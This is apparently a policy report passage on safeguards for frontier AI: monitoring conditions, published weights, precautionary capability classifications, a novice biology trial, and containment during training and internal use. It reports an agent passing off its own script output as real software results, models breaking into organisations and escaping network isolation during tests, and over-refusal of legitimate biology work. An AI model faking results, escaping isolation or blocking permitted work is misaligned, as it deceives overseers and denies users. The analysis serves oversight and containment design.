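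Engineers must also be able to change whatever might turn out to be wrong, at a cost they can bear. This requirement applies to each part of a project separately. For example, Hanford's plant for turning liquid waste into glass could start before anyone had decided how to treat the sludge.

The observations have to reveal the danger itself. At Nicoll Highway, the strut alarm was designed to detect overloaded struts, but the danger was struts carrying too little load.

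After the first reliable sign of a problem, people must have enough time to notice it, decide what to do and do it before the harm occurs. If the failure could be sudden, the action level has to be low enough to leave that time, or the builders shouldn't rely on observation.

Finally, somebody must have the authority to stop the work and be expected to use it when measurements reach a level chosen in advance. That level can change if new evidence shows it was wrong, but the people under pressure to finish shouldn't be the ones to change it. Singapore's Land Transport Authority later took over hiring monitoring contractors so that the builder no longer controlled the instruments.

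A project that meets four of these conditions can still fail because of the fifth. For example, even an excellent monitoring system is useless unless someone checks the readings and can alter the structure in response.

### An AI service and published weights

A developer can run a model on its own computers and offer it as a service, or publish the weights for anyone to download and run. The five conditions lead to very different conclusions in these two cases.

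| Condition | Service on the developer's computers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Known limits on the worst credible case | The developer has to allow for better prompts, new tools and the theft of the weights | It also has to allow for any further training that users might do, for as long as copies exist |
| Ability to change the design | It can change filters, restrict accounts or withdraw the model | It can release a new version but can't recall the old one |
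| Observations that reveal the danger | It can monitor requests and answers, but not what people do with them | It sees only what users choose to report or what investigators discover |
| Enough warning | This depends on how quickly misuse leads to harm | A warning may help potential victims, but the developer can't stop the misuse |
| Authority to stop | It can name someone and set the level in advance | The decision to publish is the last one it can make |

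A service can therefore meet the conditions, but the ability to switch it off isn't enough. Suppose a monitor detects 20% of the cases in which someone gets seriously harmful help. On average, it will miss four cases before it catches one, and 14 cases have to happen before it has a 95% chance of catching at least one. A developer might accept that detection rate for attempts at petty fraud, where it can improve the filter after the first few cases. It couldn't accept the same rate for instructions that let a group make a pathogen, because the group keeps the instructions after the developer withdraws the model.

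For that kind of harm, the service behaves like a structure that fails without warning, so the developer has to install the relevant filter before release. The developer can still learn from use in other areas by releasing the abilities whose misuse it can notice and correct, and holding back those where a single successful misuse would be unacceptable, much as DOE separated the liquid waste from the sludge. It also needs strong weight security from the start, since a theft would amount to publishing the weights.

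The monitoring can go wrong in the same ways as at Nicoll Highway. A developer that watches only for blocked requests might welcome a fall in their number when people have found a way past the filter. Like any null result, a lack of alarms needs a positive control, such as harmful requests that the developer plants. If the monitor raises more alarms than expected, the developer should find an explanation that fits all the evidence, including user reports and its own investigations, before raising the threshold to make the number look normal.

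Published weights fail the second condition, on which the rest of the method depends. The developer can't start with a design for the most probable case and correct it later. Like an engineer designing a part that nobody can reach again, it has to design for the worst credible case before it publishes. Users can remove a filter or train away refusals, so the safeguard has to survive both, such as a lack of the dangerous ability. If the developer can't show that its safeguard would survive, the remaining one is to keep the weights private.

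Offering the model as a service first, and publishing the weights only after a period without incidents, could reduce the expected loss from publishing. In the earlier worked example, with a 20% chance of danger and a loss of 200, publishing at once has an expected loss of 40. Suppose a period as a service would expose 90% of dangerous models, without false alarms, and let the developer act before any harm occurred. If there were no incidents, the chance of danger would fall to 2.4%, and the expected loss from publishing to 4.9.

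But users of the service work through the developer's filters and can't retrain the model freely. If only 30% of the models that would be dangerous once published were exposed during this period, the chance of danger after a clean record would still be 14.9%, and the expected loss would be 29.8. The developer would learn more by having a skilled team use secure computers to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

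Publishing a model's weights sooner lets outside researchers examine them closely and find faults that the developer missed, and it lets people run the model without depending on one company. The extra danger may also be small if equally capable weights are already public. A developer can include these points in its estimate of the loss, and they can make publication the better choice. But publication still can't be reversed, so any measurement that could change the decision has to come first.

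## Choosing AI safeguards when the evidence is ambiguous

A developer often finishes its tests without knowing whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. It still has to choose safeguards, and its choice depends on whether it thinks the evidence must show that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

### Two burdens of proof

A developer can apply a safeguard only after it has shown that a model is dangerous, or it can apply the safeguard unless it has ruled the danger out. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Medicines regulators put the burden on the company that wants to sell the drug.

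The two rules disagree only when results are ambiguous. Suppose a policy calls for a filter if a model gives novices at least 10 percentage points of extra help. Under either rule, the developer leaves the filter off if a trial puts the extra help between 1 and 6 points, and applies it if the range is 12 to 20 points. But if the range is 4 to 15 points, the developer applies the filter only under the rule that danger must be ruled out. Weak tests produce wide ranges, so the choice of rule most affects developers who have done little testing.

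Under the loss-ratio rule, a developer's burden of proof implies how bad it considers one mistake relative to the other. A developer that adds a filter only when it is 95% sure the model is dangerous is acting as if a needless filter were 19 times as bad as an unsafe release. Few people would defend that ratio if the danger were a weapon that could kill thousands. A developer that removes the filter only when it is 95% sure the model is safe is acting as if an unsafe release were 19 times as bad as a needless filter.

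If a developer must rule out danger before going without safeguards, it has to activate them as a precaution when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in four prominent decisions between May 2025 and August 2026.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic judged in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to need only ASL-2 protections. But the model had improved on tasks used as proxies for steps towards a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model, even if it didn't yet know whether they were necessary. It wanted to be ready early and expected to find faults in the protections once it was running them.

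That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 at some of the substitute tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. These results didn't settle whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a weapon, and Anthropic said such questions take longer to answer as models approach a threshold. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4. It also left Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved more modestly, under ASL-2, so it wasn't applying the stricter level to every new model.

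The main safeguard was a set of classifiers that block a narrow range of harmful information, which at first covered only biological weapons. To train them, Anthropic classed uses of its models as prohibited, permissible but related to the danger, or clearly permissible, then generated examples of each. The classifiers were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past all of a system's defences. Anthropic didn't try to block every isolated fact, because its experts thought an attacker would mostly need repeated help over a long period.

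To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in 27 minutes, but at 10 megabits a second it would take more than 18 days, which gives the company time to notice. (These figures are invented, and Anthropic called its own limits preliminary.)

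Anthropic described the extra computing needed for the classifiers as "moderate" and expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests. Organisations it had vetted could get exemptions. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent and biology

Two months later, OpenAI faced a similar question about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer to carry out tasks. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI reports that the agent was about as good as the earlier o3 model at most tasks but better at those that required finding and combining many sources. On ten such questions, chosen because o3 usually failed them, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. But when the agent couldn't install some biological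 design software, it wrote its own scripts and passed off their output as the software's.

OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, but a beginner would still need practical skills. Some of its mistakes could have set back a semi-experienced person by months.

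OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, and these tests couldn't show how far a novice would get. Part of SecureBio's testing also went wrong, because the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches, and its scores fell below o3's. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the launch as High anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the agent would refuse prompts that might be intended to help make a bioweapon, and other systems would flag suspect requests for expert review. Refusing everything that might be intended for a weapon also means refusing some ordinary biology requests. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it applied the same classification and again said it had no definitive evidence.

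### GPT-5.3-Codex and cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, OpenAI had judged its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex to be below its High threshold but expected its models to cross it soon. With the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, OpenAI stopped trying to prove that its models were still below the threshold. It said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High but couldn't rule it out.

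It was unclear whether the model could fully automate a cyberattack. Fortune (2026) lists the safeguards: safety training, automated monitoring, advanced abilities only for trusted users, and enforcement that draws on intelligence about attackers. These limits also affect people who defend networks, and OpenAI offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence. In March, within a month of introducing the safeguards for a specialised coding product, OpenAI extended them to a general-purpose model with a much wider group of users (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

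### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It immediately tightened Astra's isolation and the protection of its weights, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after reaching its conclusion.

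By 1 September, OpenAI had much more direct evidence of whether Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the attacks on a browser and an operating system, in which experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the official version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. These tests addressed doubts about whether the model needed human help and whether the target was realistic.

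The evidence was still mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Different test conditions might explain the conflict, since Irregular's tests had no public internet access, while OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 subordinate agents. Two successes also don't obviously amount to the "many" systems in the definition of Critical. OpenAI went with the more worrying results, as an engineer would when unable to explain why two measurements disagreed.

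This decision probably had the largest drawbacks of the four. The monitoring takes up computing power, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also acknowledges great cost and delays to research, including pauses in training. The company applied the same burden of proof to individual alarms. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The safeguards also interrupt customers' work. Axios reports that when a safeguard flags a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

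### What became of the four classifications

| Classification | Applied | Later standing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | May 2025 | Neither confirmed nor relaxed by February 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent as High in biology | July 2025 | Never confirmed for the agent; Astra had the same precautionary label in September 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | February 2026 | Overtaken by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI assessed as High, and by Astra |
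| Astra as possibly Critical in cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | Confirmed by OpenAI on 1 September 2026 |

The entry for Opus 4 is partly an inference. In February 2026, Anthropic named Sonnet 4 as its most capable model with only ASL-2 protections, so the more capable Opus 4 can't have returned to that level. None of the four cases is a clear example of a company withdrawing the stricter classification. The rule doesn't always lead to strict safeguards, though, since the companies cleared Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

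OpenAI confirmed its suspicion about Astra in 25 days, while its suspicion about biology was still unresolved after almost 14 months. The main reason is probably that testers can let a model try to break into real software on an isolated computer and see whether the exploit works, but nobody can run the equivalent test with a biological weapon.

Developers also have less incentive to resolve the question once the safeguard exists, because a reassuring trial would save only the running costs. A temporary precaution can therefore easily become permanent. To prevent this, a developer could announce the classification together with the date of its next review and the evidence that would justify confirming or relaxing it.

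### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, while explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that capability levels fixed in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

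Both statements can be true because a test can be useful for clearing models and nearly useless for convicting them. Suppose that 95% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones would pass a virology exam. A model that fails is probably safe, since failure divides the odds of danger by three. A model that passes has hardly moved the odds, which rise by a factor of only 1.1. The exam was informative while models were failing it, and it stopped being informative when they improved. (These percentages are invented.)

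Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found the results ambiguous too. Trials also took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other developers and governments to act. Instead, the evidence was ambiguous. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution, and its uncertainty left it with what it called a "weak external case" for asking others to do the same. It cited this, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that no company could meet alone as reasons for rewriting the policy.

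### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Six days before Anthropic's announcement, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest trial yet of whether AI models help beginners in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

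Participants did five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The first was a preliminary exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid. In the next three, which formed the core sequence, they grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA and produced virus particles. In the last, they measured RNA. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours before the groups were assigned, in how to use AI models. They received goals without instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

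The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The trial started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success in advance. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

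Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. On cell culture, the easiest of the three core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with AI also succeeded at it about six days sooner.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% chance that the effect was positive. They also divided the tasks that followed the preliminary exercise into 22 smaller steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These analyses are weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose the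 pooling after they saw how few people had finished. But the pattern across the steps suggests that AI helped people get further even when they didn't reach the end.

The trial was too small for an outcome this rare. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A finding of "no significant difference", taken alone, would therefore make such a doubling only about 1.5 times less likely relative to no effect. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the trial would have needed roughly 315 people in each group, about four times as many as it had.

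Whether the trial is reassuring depends partly on how a policy measures help. A standard 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. If the policy's threshold is 10 extra points, as in the invented rule for the biology filter, the trial is evidence that mid-2025 models were below it. If the threshold is a doubling of the success rate, the trial is inconclusive, because doubling 6.6% would add 6.6 points, which is within the interval. For a catastrophic harm, the relative increase may matter more, since twice as many successful attackers would be a disaster even if most attempts still failed.

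### Why the trial doesn't refute the test scores

The models in the trial had done very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts. Yet beginners who used them did about as well as beginners who didn't. Both results can be right, because the written tests didn't measure what beginners could do with the models' answers.

Experts write the questions in most biology tests, using technical terms and including the relevant details. A beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate.

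Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Many participants also may not have used the models fully, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for analysis. But underuse can't be the whole explanation, because the people who used AI more didn't do better at cell culture.

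The trial is therefore good evidence against using an exam score to measure the danger from novices. It isn't evidence that the scores are wrong, or that the models would be equally unhelpful to a trained biologist who can spot mistakes. It also left out important parts of making a weapon, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and the models might help with those more or less than they did with the lab work. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

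The result is also old, since Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time the paper appeared. A developer could use the trial to estimate the gap between scores and practical help in mid-2025, but would have to repeat at least part of the trial to find out whether the gap has closed.

### Do published results support the companies' verdicts?

In mid-2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety work of AI companies, published a post titled *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He pointed out that OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three biology tests and did well on a fourth, but OpenAI said its models were only "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats. OpenAI didn't explain how it had reached that conclusion or what scores would have changed it. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results without comparing them to human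 scores. Anthropic said Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern, but explained little about what the thresholds meant.

He also thought the companies' tests were drawing out too little of what their models could do. Meta had ruled out dangerous cyber abilities based on its tests. Other researchers later repeated those tests with better methods and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. He didn't think Meta's model was dangerous, but he objected that the company's evidence couldn't have ruled that out.

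One reader replied that very high thresholds could be reasonable, because test scores are weak evidence of practical usefulness. The trial by Hong and colleagues later gave this view some support. But the main criticism still stands, because a company that sets a high threshold for this reason can say so.

OpenAI's reporting has improved since then. The Astra system card gives an "indicative threshold" for each biology test that OpenAI uses to judge High ability, mostly based on what a strong expert would score. It also reports a cautious upper figure that counts every refusal as a correct answer, because the model may refuse questions it could answer correctly.

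| Biology test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two of the four thresholds on its unadjusted scores and three after the adjustment. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution and said laboratory studies might eventually change this classification. Outsiders can now see roughly how OpenAI got from the scores to the classification, which they couldn't do with o3.

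They still can't tell how many thresholds a model must pass, or why matching an expert on an exam should mean that a novice could use the model to cause harm. OpenAI is considering dropping the last two tests in the table because models may have reached the limit of what they can measure. That would leave two tests, with a score above the threshold on one and below it on the other. For the higher Critical level, OpenAI set thresholds for three new tests, partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary.

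Anthropic made a different change, rating risk by considering its safeguards together with its models' abilities. On that basis, its February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". A company that applies strict safeguards has to show that they work, rather than that the model is incapable, so critics should now direct much of Stein-Perlman's question at the tests of filters and weight security. The older problem remains at Anthropic too, as METR's criticism of its staff survey on automated research showed.

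### Objections to acting on suspicion

Precaution can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High, but according to Fortune, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it as the first model that "hits" High. The public could easily take the label as a finding. Anthropic was more careful about Opus 4, but a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was still unsure how a model reaching ASL-3 differed from being treated as if it had.

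Companies could avoid much of this confusion by using separate labels for "shown" and "not ruled out". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and for publishing a detailed account of its tests. So precaution doesn't necessarily damage a company's credibility with outsiders. Persuading governments to impose the same safeguards on everyone is harder, because "we can't rule it out" is a good reason for a company to accept a burden voluntarily but a much weaker reason for a government to impose that burden on the company's competitors. Anthropic's experience suggests that precaution can't replace the missing evidence when a company is trying to persuade governments. Waiting for proof wouldn't have supplied that evidence either, though it might have given Anthropic a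 stronger motive to look for it.

Safeguards also burden legitimate users, with no benefit if the model turns out to be harmless. The Astra results give a rough idea of how large that burden is. Counting refusals as correct raises the model's score on questions about errors in unpublished laboratory protocols by 15 percentage points, so it refused or only partly answered at least 15% of them. Biologists based these questions on procedures from their own work, so users with no interest in weapons would presumably meet some of the same refusals. In cybersecurity, OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends.

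Developers can block less legitimate work without giving up the precaution. Anthropic limited its classifiers to a narrow subject and exempted vetted organisations, and OpenAI applies its strictest refusals to accounts it considers higher risk. These measures help established laboratories and security companies more than students or independent researchers, who find it harder to prove they are legitimate. Developers should therefore count blocked legitimate work as a loss when deciding how broad to make a filter, and measure it as carefully as they measure jailbreaks.

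The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that waiting for proof may leave no time to act. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma": early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society exposed. The trial by Hong and colleagues took almost eight months from its first session to publication. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity just under seven months before it declared one Critical. If abilities in biology grew as fast, a developer that began such a trial when it first suspected a problem might not get the results until its models had also passed the next threshold.

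Speed alone doesn't justify every precaution, because someone could use the same argument to demand any restriction on any new model. The argument is strongest when the safeguard takes longer to build than the danger might take to arrive, and when the developer can remove the safeguard afterwards. A biology filter meets both conditions. If the developer builds the filter first and the trial results are reassuring, it has used some computing power and blocked some legitimate requests, and it can narrow the filter the same day. If it waits and the trial finds real danger, it has to start building the filter while people are already using the model.

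## What evidence is needed before training, testing, internal use and release

Developers have to work out by what stage each safeguard must be ready and how much they will know about the model by then. The model's isolation, for example, has to work before the first test, but they can finish the biology filter just before release.

Older safety policies concentrated on release. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that several practices for managing them have fallen behind.

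OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) set out three stages: research, internal deployment to staff, and external deployment to customers. A model needs a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model to behave well. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's behavior and on controls in the surrounding system.

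### Before training

Before training, there is no model to test, so the developer has to forecast from earlier models, and those forecasts can go out of date quickly. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Suppose a developer expects the length of task its models can complete to double every eight months, but it now doubles every four. For a model due in six months, the developer would forecast a 1.7-fold increase, but the actual increase would be 2.8-fold.

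Training a smaller model first helps, but dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, a limitation listed in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Most of the firm evidence at this stage therefore concerns the developer's own defences. The developer can test whether an intruder could reach the weights, whether its best existing model can break out of isolation, and whether its monitors catch misbehaviour that staff have planted. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing this work before the final training run to keep the burden low. A fault found then doesn't leave expensive computers idle or delay a launch.

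Anthropic delayed training for this purpose in November 2026, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January. It said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) says the delay applies to the model's release, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and WPXI say it applies to pretraining. The Scripps News article describes the pause in releases as a separate decision.

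No incident prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. The company was also training sensitive models on isolated computers and had dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued.

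The number of vulnerabilities fixed shows how much work Anthropic has done, but not how many remain. A developer can estimate the remainder by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50/30, or 100. The teams have found 80 between them, so about 20 remain. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. A developer could still decide in advance how low the estimate must be, which would give "satisfied" a definite meaning.

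### Testing a model nobody has measured

The first tests of a new model are risky because nobody yet knows what it can do. In 2026, four companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates. OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July, about a week after Hugging Face detected an intruder. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic said that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed one case in August, and in September Google disclosed three from the previous May.

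Claude models breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so some breaches went unnoticed for about three months. Meta's model got onto the internet because of a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, an outside company. A developer therefore has to hold its contractors to the same isolation standard as its own staff and review test records as they come in instead of waiting for a complaint.

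Breaches of three organisations in 141,000 runs work out to about one per 47,000 runs. This rate is rough because several runs may have contributed to one breach and many probably had no opportunity to cause one. But if each run carried that risk, a developer that first ran 299 trial tests would have had only about a 0.6% chance of seeing a breach. The absence of a breach in a pilot that small is therefore no reason to relax the isolation.

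Suppose the developer wants at most a 10% chance of any breach in the next 141,000 runs. Its isolation must then fail no more than once in about 1.3 million runs, and showing this directly would take about 4 million trials without a failure. If the isolation has two independent layers and a breach requires both to fail, each layer can fail as often as once in about 1,160 runs. The developer could show that with about 3,500 trials of each layer without a failure.

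The calculation assumes the layers are independent, but one wrong setting might open both. Different people should therefore configure the two layers, and testers should check that each holds with the other switched off. Since July, OpenAI has combined sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. It continually tests these defenses by having teams of its strongest models try to get out.

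Those attackers are existing models, and the next model may be better at escaping than they are. A developer can allow for this by giving the attackers advantages that the new model won't have, such as the plans of the isolation system, a foothold inside the first layer, or help from human experts. The developer should also keep real passwords, customer data and live connections out of the test environment to limit the damage an escape could do.

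The order of the tests also matters. A team can start with written questions, which need no tools, then move to tasks on isolated computers, and finally give the model the tools and time that a skilled attacker would have. If the model does much better than forecast at one step, the team should strengthen the isolation before the next. The version without refusals, which testers use to measure ability, needs the strictest weight security from the start, even if the company never plans to release it.

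### Pausing and continuing training

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company restored a more limited way of running code, then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

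OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to observe the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*.

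Smaller training runs are good for finding faults, such as an automatic grader that rewards cheating, but a clean result proves little about a larger run. If a model from a small run ignores the honeypots in 300 tests, the developer has ruled out an attack rate above 1%. At a 1% rate, the model could still attempt 10,000 attacks in a large run with a million practice tasks.

Runs of several sizes are more informative than one. Suppose the attack rate is 0.1% in the smallest run, 0.4% in a run with ten times the computing power, and 1.6% in a run with a hundred times. The rate quadruples at each step, so the developer should expect about 6% after another tenfold increase. The smallest run alone would have looked reassuring. The rate could still depart suddenly from this pattern, so the developer should also pause the large run at set points for tests.

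In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new abilities emerge at each level.

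The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for training data, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should penalise attempts to exploit the training tasks, measure how often a model recognises a test, and block the run if that rate passes a set level. They should keep records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can trust the records. Automatic graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could then learn to hide its intentions from the people and systems that read that reasoning.

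Under OpenAI's proposed principles for training safety, several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Those in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. That would give them a reason to take it seriously, but also a reason to describe the evidence favourably, so at least one person with a veto should have no stake in the run.

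Eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines, a research model in training got past its network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The escape came two months after the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI had already tightened its isolation by then. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access.

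OpenAI has also built a control system that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, but the order may take much longer to arrive. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and its staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the 35 seconds make up about 1% of the time between the concern and the stop. Faster detection, or pausing the model as soon as the alert is issued, would save far more time than speeding up the control system.

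### Internal use

A model may get access to the internet, internal messages, code and infrastructure when a developer's own staff start using it. OpenAI's main concerns at this stage are that the model might bypass security restrictions or leak sensitive data. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

The model may also help build its successors by writing training data or grading answers, which can spread its faults to them. OpenAI's guidelines therefore call for records of everywhere a model's output has gone. A developer that later discovers a fault can use these records to find and remove the affected data.

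If the only evidence comes from isolated tests, internal use should be limited. In November, Anthropic reported that it had limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It also plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research later ones, though CyberScoop describes this as an experiment.

A waiting period gives the developer evidence only if staff use the model during it, and how much depends on how they use it. Suppose they give it 1,000 monitored tasks a day with limited permissions, and the monitor catches 70% of serious misconduct. If 14 days pass without a confirmed case, the developer can rule out serious misconduct in more than about 0.03% of tasks with 95% confidence, assuming the tasks are independent. The result applies only to tasks like those staff gave the model, so each large increase in permissions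 needs its own trial period.

Outside assessors can see more at this stage than after release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access similar to an employee's. These arrangements are most useful if the assessors report before the developer decides on the next stage.

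### Release

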